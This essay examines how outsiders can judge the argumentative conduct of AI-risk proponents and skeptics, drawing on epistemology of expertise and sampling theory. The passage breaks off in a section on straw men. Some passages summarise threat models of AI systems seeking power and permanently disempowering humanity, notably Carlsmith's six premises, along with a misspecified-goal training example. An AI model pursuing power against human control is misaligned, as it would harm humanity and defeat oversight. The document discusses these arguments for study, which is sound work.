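# Choosing Representative Exemplars When Judging the Epistemic Conduct of AI Risk Camps

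## Why outsiders judge camps by conduct, and where sampling enters

Researchers, executives and commentators disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe or even human extinction. Proponents think the risk is serious, while skeptics reject or heavily discount that claim, for whatever reason. Most people who follow the dispute cannot check the technical arguments, so many of them instead judge which side argues more responsibly, which is easier. Epistemic conduct is how someone handles evidence, argument, criticism and their own errors, as distinct from whether their conclusion is true. People usually assess the conduct of a few well-known figures and extend the verdict to everyone on the same side. Those few are exemplars, meaning people whose conduct serves as evidence about others, and each side as a whole is a camp.

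Deferring to experts does not solve the problem, because they disagree too. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The clusters do not simply separate worried experts from unworried ones, since 78% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Proponents may conclude that skeptics have not read the literature, though skeptics may answer that people who doubt a field's worth seldom learn its vocabulary.

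General ability is not enough either. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without being an expert or knowing how worried he ought to be, so most readers can expect to be in the same position.

### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard form. A novice faces two putative experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions of his own in the field, or too little confidence in them to act as referee, and will not become an expert before he has to decide. Can he still have good reason to trust one more than the other? Goldman lists five sources of evidence he might use:

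1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

The experts' arguments help a novice less than they seem to, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other never manages one in return, the first shows "dialectical superiority". The novice infers from this that the first expert has greater expertise, and from the greater expertise that the expert's conclusion is more likely to be right, though either inference can fail. Goldman warns in particular against reading much into quickness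 and polish, which coaching can supply.

Counting heads has a different weakness. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asks how much the followers' agreement adds. Write X for the fact that one expert believes a claim H, and Y for the fact that a second expert believes it. A novice who learns both should revise his opinion of H by the ratio

P(X | H) × P(Y | X and H) ÷ [P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and not H)].

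If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when H is false as when H is true, the two terms containing Y cancel, and the ratio is the same as for the first expert alone. His agreement adds nothing even if he follows only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether H is true. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but he denies that the principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Credentials have the same problem, since on Goldman's account they also rest on agreement with the people who award them.

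An outsider can more easily find out about experts' interests. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias across a whole discipline is much harder to see, because the other experts a novice might consult share it.

Track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Most people today couldn't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in the year 2130, but anyone there on the day can check an expert's forecast. When an expert repeatedly gets such forecasts right, novices can verify the expert's competence without acquiring it themselves. In the AI dispute, this works for nearer forecasts, such as what a system will be able to do by a given year, but not for the main question of extinction, because nobody would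 survive to confirm a correct prediction of it.

### What irresponsible argument looks like

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful than Goldman. She thinks that someone with a high-school education and access to the Web can judge scientific testimony well enough for democratic purposes. Her criteria have since appeared in a Reuters Institute (2026) paper for journalists. The layperson asks whether a speaker has the relevant expertise, is honest, and is epistemically responsible, then checks whether the people who pass these tests agree.

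Levels of expertise range from laypersons to the leaders of a field. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, earlier fraud, cherry-picked data and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Responsibility, the third test, is closest to what people mean when they say that a side argues badly. Anderson defines it as accountability to the community of inquirers, which means responding to the evidence and objections that other competent people raise. She gives four signs of irresponsibility. The first is evading peer review, for example by withholding data for no good reason or going to the press before going to colleagues. The second is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without replying to the refutation. The third is promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, and the fourth is willingly associating with people who do.

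Anderson calls the second marker dialogic irrationality, and her example shows why a layperson can detect it. Someone who denies evolution asserts that there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist describes a series of them, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. The denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not replied to the paleontologist. If the denier had objected that two of the animals were reptiles, the objection would have been false, but it would have responded to the evidence, and the listener could not have called it dialogically irrational.

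A grader can assess this kind of conduct by asking whether a speaker answers the strongest objection or only the weakest, and whether the speaker admits an error once someone has pointed it out. Gowers offers a useful scale for the first question, dividing a dispute into layers. The bottom layer consists of the arguments that occur to people when they first think about the dispute, the next of the standard rejoinders, the next of replies to those, and so on. Someone who still repeats a bottom-layer argument long after the rejoinder became common knowledge earns a low grade. Gowers also gives an example of admitting error. He writes that until recently his own objections to extinction risk were bottom-layer ones, and that he had offered little more in a three-hour recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents.

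Some of these criteria are harder for a novice to apply than Anderson allows. To catch a speaker cherry-picking, for example, one must know what the speaker left out. *No trespassing! Abandoning the novice/expert problem* grants that the criteria are useful but argues more generally that a novice would need real expertise to apply them deeply enough to escape skepticism about testimony. Anderson herself advises laypersons to suspend judgment where experts have not reached a consensus. Her worked case is climate change, on which experts had reached one. There is no consensus on AI risk, so a reader who compares the conduct of the two sides in order to choose between them is using her criteria for a purpose she did not propose.

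### Five choices between a person and a camp

Goldman's novice judges two people, and most of Anderson's tests also apply to one speaker at a time. Elinor Clark points out in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* that both sets of criteria were designed for individual experts and do not fully carry over to groups. Anderson still draws conclusions about groups when she discusses a dispute over past temperatures, moving from two named critics of a climate reconstruction to what "denialists" in general do when others answer them. Her criteria for judging a speaker do not justify that further inference.

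In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) discusses three people. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, but Ball finds that he had little to add when CNN pressed him for a scenario. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at 10% or more, a number that Ball says seems to come from nowhere. Ball accepts that both men are acting in good faith. He also says that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's views on AI consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. The line under the headline says that most predictions by "the people who work in AI" have been wrong. Ball has other arguments, and he is hard on optimists too, but three people are too few to support a claim about a whole industry.

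Anyone who judges a camp by the conduct of its members has to make five choices: how to define the camps, which people to pick, which of their statements to use, how to grade those statements, and how to generalize from the grades. An invented example shows how much each choice affects the result. Ines, a pharmacist, wants to know whether proponents or skeptics of AI risk argue more responsibly. She sorts people into camps by whether they think AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. From each camp she picks the three people she has seen named most often, and for each person she takes the first four public statements that a web search returns. A statement gets one point if it answers the best objection the other side had made by that date, and zero otherwise. Her proponents score 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 9 out of 12, and her skeptics score 2, 2 and 0, for a total of 4 out of 12. She concludes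 that proponents argue more responsibly than skeptics.

Ines has been careful, but she could reasonably have chosen differently at every step. Her best-scoring proponent puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If she required a higher figure before calling a risk serious, this person would count as a skeptic, and the result would become 5 out of 8 for the proponents against 8 out of 16 for the skeptics. The gap would shrink from 42 percentage points to 12.5, even though everyone's statements stayed the same.

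The skeptic with no points is a television pundit. If Ines replaced him with a little-known professor who answers the objection every time, the skeptics would have 8 points and trail by one. If the pundit is unusually poor for a skeptic and Ines presents him as typical, she has put up a weak man. His four statements were clips of about twenty seconds each. If she kept him but used statements from his newspaper columns, where he answers the objection half the time, the skeptics would have 6 points.

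To grade the statements, Ines has to know which objection is the best one, and that is partly a technical question, which she had hoped to avoid. Finally, she uses 24 statements by six people to draw a conclusion about everyone who holds either view.

Survey researchers have names for the parts of Ines's second choice. The population is everyone the conclusion is about, here all proponents or all skeptics. The sampling frame is the list she draws from, which may leave out part of the population. Hers is unwritten and contains only the people whose names happen to reach her. The selection rule is how she picks from the frame, and her rule, also unwritten, is to take the most familiar names.

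Other people's lists often serve as sampling frames. The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls reducing that risk a global priority, would make a convenient frame for proponents, though it omits everyone who shares the worry but did not sign. After Coxon's resignation, the news outlet Zeteo published *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a list of nine experts with similar warnings. A reader who learns about the proponents from that article has a frame of nine people chosen because they gave alarming warnings in public.

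A case that Anderson reports illustrates how the three terms differ. Opponents of the consensus on global warming circulated the Oregon Petition, which claimed 31,072 signers. About 1,400 of them claimed a doctorate in a climate-related subject. *Scientific American* took a random sample of 30 of these signers and found one active climate researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. Random selection is a fair rule, but the frame included only signers who claimed such doctorates, so the result is not direct evidence about scientists who doubted the consensus and never signed.

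### Three conclusions that need different evidence

Ines might want to conclude that a particular person is trustworthy, that a camp is generally trustworthy, or that a position is true. Her scores bear most directly on the first conclusion, and even that would rest on only four statements.

Inferring a camp's conduct from one person's is weak for reasons beyond sampling. Clark describes a research team whose leader is competent and well-meaning but where a member doing a central part of the work is corrupt. She also describes a group that sound checks make reliable even though some of its members are not. A camp in a public dispute has no lead investigator and no common procedure for catching mistakes, so one member's good habits give less assurance about the rest than they would in a research team. A member's bad habits do not necessarily extend to the rest either, and whether followers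 share the blame for a leader's conduct depends on what they did about it. Anderson advises accepting a consensus of trustworthy experts despite a few cases of error or dishonesty among its participants.

The reader needs Goldman's second inference to move from a judgment about a camp to a conclusion about whether its claims are true, and that inference only raises the probability that they are. People can argue carefully from little evidence, and a bias shared by a whole field will mislead its careful members too. A careless speaker may be repeating something that better-informed people worked out properly.

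A hypothetical example shows how quickly the evidence weakens. Suppose that the camp with the true position is better behaved 60% of the time, and that comparing six famous people identifies the better-behaved camp 70% of the time, whichever camp that is. The comparison then favors the camp that is right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. A reader who began at even odds should now be 54% confident in the camp the comparison favors. If she could grade every member of both camps without error, her confidence would rise to 60%.

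## Who belongs to each camp

Ines, the pharmacist in the example above, sorted people only by whether they believe AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. People who agree on that can disagree about nearly everything else. This is easiest to see among skeptics, because the argument for serious risk has several steps and different skeptics can reject different ones.

### Six places to leave an argument

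Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides what he considers the core argument for concern into six premises. Joseph Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. His argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to represent what they would gain by holding power over people. The premises concern the period up to 2070, and the percentage after each is the probability Carlsmith gave it, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

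1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth (65%).
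5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach (95%).

The six numbers multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Anyone who reaches the conclusion by this route has to accept all six premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the premises without the conditions, so that a person can accept or reject each one separately. Of the 64 (2⁶) possible combinations, 63 include at least one rejected premise, which is enough to avoid the conclusion.

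People who reject Carlsmith's argument can hold very different views, depending on which premise they reject. Someone can reject premise 1 because they doubt that anyone will build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Someone else can accept the first five premises but reject premise 6, perhaps because our artificial successors might be wiser and more numerous than we are. A person who welcomes such successors expects AI to take over and doesn't mind. They agree with Carlsmith about how the technology will develop, yet Ines would put them in the same camp as the person who thinks such systems are impossible.

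Thorstad himself stops accepting the argument at premises 3 and 4, which rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for so many goals that agents with very different goals will pursue it. He thinks something can be useful for many goals without everyone pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument requires that artificial agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he thinks its defenders have shown only much weaker tendencies.

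He grants that training can give a system the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable. Part of his evidence is a conversation with GPT-4o, which refused to consider giving every living human tumors in order to speed up cancer research. A proponent can fairly reply that the refusal is stronger evidence of how the model answers a question than of how a more powerful system would act.

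Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, raised another kind of objection on Lex Fridman's podcast, which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reconstruct from the transcript in *Why They Disagree*. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures appearing along the way. He thinks people will have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. In Carlsmith's terms, this is mostly an objection to premise 5, since LeCun accepts that some systems will misbehave but denies that the damage would grow beyond control.

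### Limits of this reasoning

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, but that doesn't mean there are six schools of skeptics. He could have divided the argument differently, and in an appendix he restates it with fewer premises.

Many proponents do not rely on his argument either, and he says it is "not the only version" of the worry. Even a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI could happen if some of his premises are false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity although there was no strong incentive to. A person can therefore reject premise 2 and still be a proponent. Across the whole dispute, a skeptic has to find a fault in each route to catastrophe, while a proponent needs only one convincing route and can choose among several, so proponents need not share an argument any more than skeptics do.

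Some skeptics also reject no premise. A person who gives each of the six premises an even chance ends up at 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, which many people would call a skeptic's number. At 60% each, the result is 4.7%, close to Carlsmith's original figure. Carlsmith gave two of his premises only 40%, so if rejecting a premise means thinking it more likely false than true, he rejected two steps of his own argument. He still called the chance of such a scenario "disturbingly substantive". He is a proponent partly because of how little risk of disaster he will tolerate. He also warns that people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so dividing an argument into more steps tends to lower the final number.

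The podcast transcripts give some idea of how much views vary within each side. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Grouping the arguments by their causal story produced 38 stories on one side and 32 on the other. The most common optimistic story, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, appeared in only ten arguments. The most common pessimistic story, that a misaligned superintelligence pursues goals that have no place for humans, appeared in fourteen. These counts depend on how finely the models split the stories and on which guests one host invited, but they give little support to the idea that skeptics hold many different views while proponents all say the same thing.

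### Skeptics

Four groups of skeptics differ enough to count as strata (distinct subgroups of a camp). Other divisions are possible, and the writer Benjamin Riley has his own list.

AI ethics scholars study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and worker exploitation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that this group generally considers uncontrollable AI very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, use the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) as their example. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalized communities and is created with their help. It also wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems, even when engineers could build them.

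Deep learning critics doubt that the current approach will ever produce human-level general intelligence. They are a sizable group. Among the AI experts who answered Field's survey, only 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. Field published the results in 2025, before the advances of 2026, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. The technical doubt does not imply any particular policy. Someone who thinks language models will never be very intelligent may oppose regulating them, or may want strict rules because companies are putting unreliable products into hospitals and courts.

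Accelerationists want faster development and less regulation. Their best-known statement is a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote his belief that more technology can solve any material problem, and they note that he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". Andreessen sees stagnation and overregulation as the danger.

Skeptical lab insiders work on AI systems and expect to keep them under control. LeCun belonged to this group when he gave the interview. His remedy is to develop AI step by step and fix problems as they appear. In Field's survey, industry respondents were the most inclined to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, against 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. However, fewer than twenty of the respondents worked in industry, and not all of them at leading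 labs.

DAIR and Andreessen are on the same side of Ines's question but want nearly opposite things. If she averaged the conduct of an ethics scholar and an accelerationist, the result would describe neither. Oldenburg and Papyshev's own comparison has a similar problem, since they represent each group by one text from a prominent person or organization.

### Proponents

Forum theorists developed much of the case for extinction risk on websites such as LessWrong, mostly outside universities. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the oldest institution of this kind. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarize its 2025 statement, which predicts that a misaligned superintelligence would be motivated to disempower and kill everyone. The institute wants countries to jointly halt or strictly regulate AI development, and to build an "off switch" in advance. Mowshowitz (2026),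 another forum theorist, is less definite, writing in *AI #195* that AI capable of all remote work, or of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is one of the most active proponents among academic scientists. He is co-president and scientific director of LawZero, an organization that works on AI that is safe by design (Scott 2026, *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*). He has written an open letter asking employees of the leading AI companies to consider quitting. Scott connects the letter with efforts to slow the release of unsafe models until regulation and safer designs catch up.

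Safety staff think the danger is serious and try to reduce it from inside the companies. Carlsmith is now one of them. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* announced that he would join Anthropic in mid-November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, its AI model. Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* describes his current job as work on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He is therefore among the people Bengio is asking to think about leaving. He and Bengio fear similar outcomes but have made opposite choices about where to work.

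Company heads are the last stratum. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. All three were then running companies that were trying to build the technology it warned about, and the companies kept trying after they signed.

### Three people who are hard to place

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is one of the most prominent critics of large language models. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* describes him as a "critic/skeptic of AI", although the post is about the dangers of AI. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), he argued that companies cannot be left to police themselves. Six days later, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead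 to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning that AI will cost human lives.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a bill that would pause AI development in the United States and ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. He thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far, but says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have better ideas about regulation and about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want. He also wants an AI agency, and told the US Senate so in 2023.

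Marcus would be a skeptic if Ines sorted people by their views on language models, but much closer to Bengio than to Andreessen if she sorted them by policy. Her question was about catastrophe, so she would have to decide how many deaths caused by AI count as one. She would have to do this before looking at his conduct, or her choice could depend on which camp she wanted him in.

An ethics scholar who thinks AI is dangerous but considers talk of extinction a distraction raises a different problem. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this reasoning the Distraction Argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. The argument is that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely future disasters takes them away from people whom AI is harming now. Bristow and colleagues recount a public example from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute,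 a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who also wanted to restrain the AI industry but objected to the letter's emphasis on speculative risks.

The Distraction Argument is about priorities, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could accept it. Most ethics scholars would put the chance far lower, so Ines would usually be right to call them skeptics, but she should ask for their probability instead of inferring it from their use of the argument. She should also ask what they mean by catastrophe. One of Field's respondents thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI and not from slow harms that accumulate, such as rising inequality and the loss of a common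 view of the world. That respondent is a proponent if catastrophe is defined broadly enough to include such harms.

The hardest case may be the company head who warns of extinction and builds the technology anyway. Ines is asking what people believe, so an executive who gives a sincere warning counts as a proponent. If she went by behavior, she might put the same person with the accelerationists. Some critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. According to Bristow and colleagues, such warnings can make a company's products seem powerful, attract staff and investors, and may encourage rules that burden smaller competitors. These motives don't prove that an executive is insincere, and an outsider can rarely tell. However, counting executives as proponents also holds people like Bengio responsible for the executives' conduct, even though he is trying to persuade their employees to leave.

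### Evidence for two camps, and against them

Both sides of this argument can use Field's survey. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and most of the safety researchers among them came from a single fellowship program.

Field's two clusters, the tool view and the agent view, are sets of beliefs that tend to go together. Respondents who thought people overstate catastrophic risks were also more likely to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field did not sort the respondents themselves into two groups, so although this pattern looks like a camp, there is no count of how many held either set of beliefs in full.

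Field's respondents are harder to sort into two camps on catastrophic risks. In his results, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks (78% in his abstract), and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. Ines would have to guess which camp to put them in, since they may think that the danger is real but that the usual estimates are too high.

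These numbers have limitations. People interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer, which would inflate the 77%. The averages for safety researchers are based on about ten people at most. The link between low concern and unfamiliarity with safety research is also weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

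Roytburg and Miller studied who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers counted as mixed.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. An author counts as mixed after matching a single keyword from the other field's list, so a safety researcher who mentions fairness once is grouped with someone who divides their work evenly between the two fields. Authors who publish more have more chances to match a keyword. Roytburg and Miller's totals imply that only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed.

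The overall figure of 83.1% seems to leave out mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller report that safety researchers keep 73.5% of their collaborations within their own field, and ethics researchers keep 68.2%. Those two rates produce exactly 83.1% overall if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two, with no category for mixed authors. A defender of the two-camp picture can cite the 83.1% as evidence of separation, and a critic can answer that half of the established authors have some connection to both fields.

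Neither of them would be talking about proponents and skeptics, though. A paper on how models perform on unfamiliar data can count as safety research whatever its author thinks about extinction, and someone very worried about extinction may write an ethics paper. The study is better evidence that ethics scholars form a separate stratum than that skeptics form a camp.

Bristow and colleagues make the general case against the two-camp picture. They call the supposed conflict between ethics and safety researchers a caricature, since both groups think companies take responsibility too lightly and support many of the same policies. They also name many groups that fit neither description, including security professionals, open source developers, regulators and people outside rich countries. People disagree about whether intelligence is measurable, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether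 releasing models openly is dangerous, and someone's position on one of these questions does not determine their position on the others. Bristow and colleagues worry that people who keep hearing about two camps will start to behave as if they belonged to one.

A defender of coarse camps can grant all this and rightly reply that, on existential risk, knowing which side someone is on tells you a good deal about what they will deny. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of conclusions about existential risk, each with one from an optimist and one from a pessimist. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions conflicted, meaning that no single speaker could hold both. The same procedure found conflict in only 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about human relationships, so the high rate for existential risk is not simply a result of pairing optimists with pessimists.

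It tells you about their beliefs, but Ines wanted to know about their conduct. None of these studies measured whether anyone answers objections fairly or admits mistakes. An ethics scholar and an accelerationist may both dismiss extinction risk but treat their critics very differently. Before saying that skeptics argue badly, Ines would need to check whether conduct differs more between the two camps than among the strata within each.

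## What "representative" can mean

Suppose Ines has decided who belongs to each camp and now wants to examine the conduct of representative people from each. Which people she should choose depends on what she means by "representative."

### Six uses of one word

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers about what people mean by a representative sample. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, list the six uses they found:

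1. Unsupported praise: the writer calls a sample representative and gives no reason.
2. Absence of selective forces: nothing about the way people entered the sample favored one sort of person over another.
3. A miniature: the sample has the same proportions as the population.
4. A typical or ideal case: a single member stands for the rest.
5. Coverage: the sample includes every relevant sort of member, in whatever proportions.
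6. A placeholder: the writer uses the word loosely, then explains exactly how they chose the sample.

A commentator who calls someone "a representative skeptic" without saying how they found that person is only praising their own choice. Kruskal and Mosteller called this use of the word a "seal of approval bestowed by the writer", quoted in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020).

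Ines's own rule was to take the names she had seen most often. That rule favors people who get media attention, and a bigger sample would not remove the bias. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* asked more than 10 million Americans who they would vote for as president. It received 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt with 57% of the vote, but Roosevelt won with 62%. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, blames a procedure that favored wealthy citizens and made no correction for the millions who didn't reply.

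Random selection removes selective forces, but it guarantees little when the sample is small. If 20 members of a camp of 100 argue badly, three people drawn at random will include none of the 20 about half the time. With twelve people, the chance of missing them all falls to about 6%.

A miniature can also be very different from a sample with good coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of every 100 skeptics are deep learning critics, 25 are ethics scholars, 10 are lab insiders and 5 are accelerationists. A miniature of 20 people would have 12, 5, 2 and 1, respectively. If Ines has time for only four people, she can't build a miniature, because the accelerationists' share would be a fifth of a person. She could take one person from each stratum, but then accelerationists would make up a quarter of her sample, five times their share of the camp. The average of the four grades would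 not describe skeptics in general. Survey researchers often correct for this by weighting. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a study of suicide attempts that used a survey with extra black, Hispanic and young adult respondents, and weighted the answers to match the US civilian population. Ines could weight her four grades too, though each stratum's grade would still depend on one person.

No miniature matches its population in every respect. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer, who promoted sampling in the 1890s, compared a sample to a small barrel with the same contents as a large one. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) calls the hope for such a sample the "universal representativeness ideal" and explains why it is impossible. Nobody can check every characteristic, let alone every combination of them. If Ines tried to match four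 strata, three levels of prominence and two kinds of employer, she would have 24 combinations to fill with three people.

Kiaer wanted a sample to come from a fair procedure and to have the right composition. Zhao points out that a fair procedure can produce a lopsided sample, and argues that social scientists should call a sample representative if it is balanced on the relevant features, however they drew it. That standard is more practical for a small comparison like Ines's. But she would need to know which features correlate with good or bad conduct, and the surveys of AI opinion described above did not measure conduct.

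Kruskal and Mosteller recommended using the word "representative" only as a placeholder, followed by a description of the sampling method. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also want researchers to state their purpose. Ines especially needs to state hers if she wants one person to represent a camp, because a camp's average member is seldom its best.

### Four kinds of exemplar

A typical exemplar is someone whose conduct is near the middle for the camp. That person's conduct is evidence of how members generally behave. Typical exemplars are hard to identify, because Ines needs a rough idea of how everyone in the camp behaves before she can say who is near the middle.

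The most influential exemplar is the member who does most to shape what the public believes or what governments do. That person's conduct is relevant to judging the camp's public effect. One careless adviser to a minister may affect policy more than many careful scholars whom no minister consults. Such an adviser may never appear in the news, so prominence is only a rough guide to influence.

The best exemplar is the member who deals most carefully with evidence and objections. This person's case bears on whether the position is defensible. *'Weak Man' Arguments* (2009), a philosophy blog post, explains why by comparing a position to a roof, which a critic can bring down only by attacking the supports that carry its weight. One thoroughly good argument is enough to support a position, so defeating a weak argument leaves the position intact, but if the strongest argument fails, a weaker one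 is unlikely to succeed.

Proponents describe several routes to catastrophe, so a critic in the AI dispute would have to defeat the best argument for each. A camp's most careful member may not be the one with its strongest argument, in which case Ines would need to look at both.

The worst exemplar shows only that the camp contains such a person, which is useful if someone has denied it. As Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard note, a small, unrepresentative set of cases can refute the claim that something is absent from a population, but it supports no further conclusion about the population.

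People often confuse the typical member of a camp with the best one. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan discusses a state senator's bad arguments for drug prohibition. Because the senator was smart, articulate and experienced, Caplan concludes that he knew no decent arguments for his position, and that the vast majority of its supporters don't know any either. Caplan adds that this does not prove them wrong. If Caplan is right about the supporters, the senator is good evidence of how they argue but poor evidence of whether drugs should be prohibited.

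### One camp, four verdicts

In a hypothetical camp of 100 people, a grader puts the same ten objections to each member and counts how many they answer properly. One member answers all ten, nine answer eight, thirty answer six, forty answer five, nineteen answer two, and one answers none. That makes 500 proper answers, so the mean grade is five. Five is also the median and the most common grade.

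The member who answers all ten is a lecturer with few readers. The most influential member is a broadcaster who answers two and has two thirds of the camp's audience.

| Exemplar | Grade | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (the lecturer) | 10 | Can anyone defend the position against these objections? | Yes, against all ten |
| Typical | 5 | How do members generally argue? | They answer about half of the objections |
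| Most influential (the broadcaster) | 2 | What does most of the camp's audience hear? | Someone who fails to answer most objections |
| Worst | 0 | Does any member fail to answer every objection? | Yes, one does |

All four verdicts are correct, but each is wrong as an answer to another row's question. If Ines took the lecturer as typical, she would estimate the camp's average grade at twice its true value. If she used a typical member to estimate what the public hears, she would be too generous. Assuming the other 99 members share the remaining third of the audience equally, the average listener hears someone who answers about three objections, not five.

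Suppose the opposing camp has the same 100 grades. Even if a reader quotes everyone accurately, comparing the lecturer with the other camp's broadcaster will show an eight-point gap between two camps that behave identically, and comparing the best member of one camp with the worst member of the other will show a ten-point gap.

The imaginary camp has a typical member because its grades cluster around five. If half the members answered nine objections and half answered one, the average would still be five, but nobody would be near it. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest judging a typical case by how much the group around it varies. For a camp as divided as the skeptics, that may mean choosing a typical member of each stratum and none for the camp as a whole.

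### Straw, weak and hollow men

Philosophers who study argument have named several ways of misrepresenting the other side. In the textbook straw man, a critic distorts an opponent's argument and then refutes the distorted version. In an example from Aikin and Casey's *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), Philo reports a suggestion to amend an expensive and stressful system of job interviews for philosophers. Sophia replies that abandoning the system altogether would be undesirable, but Philo had not mentioned abandoning it.

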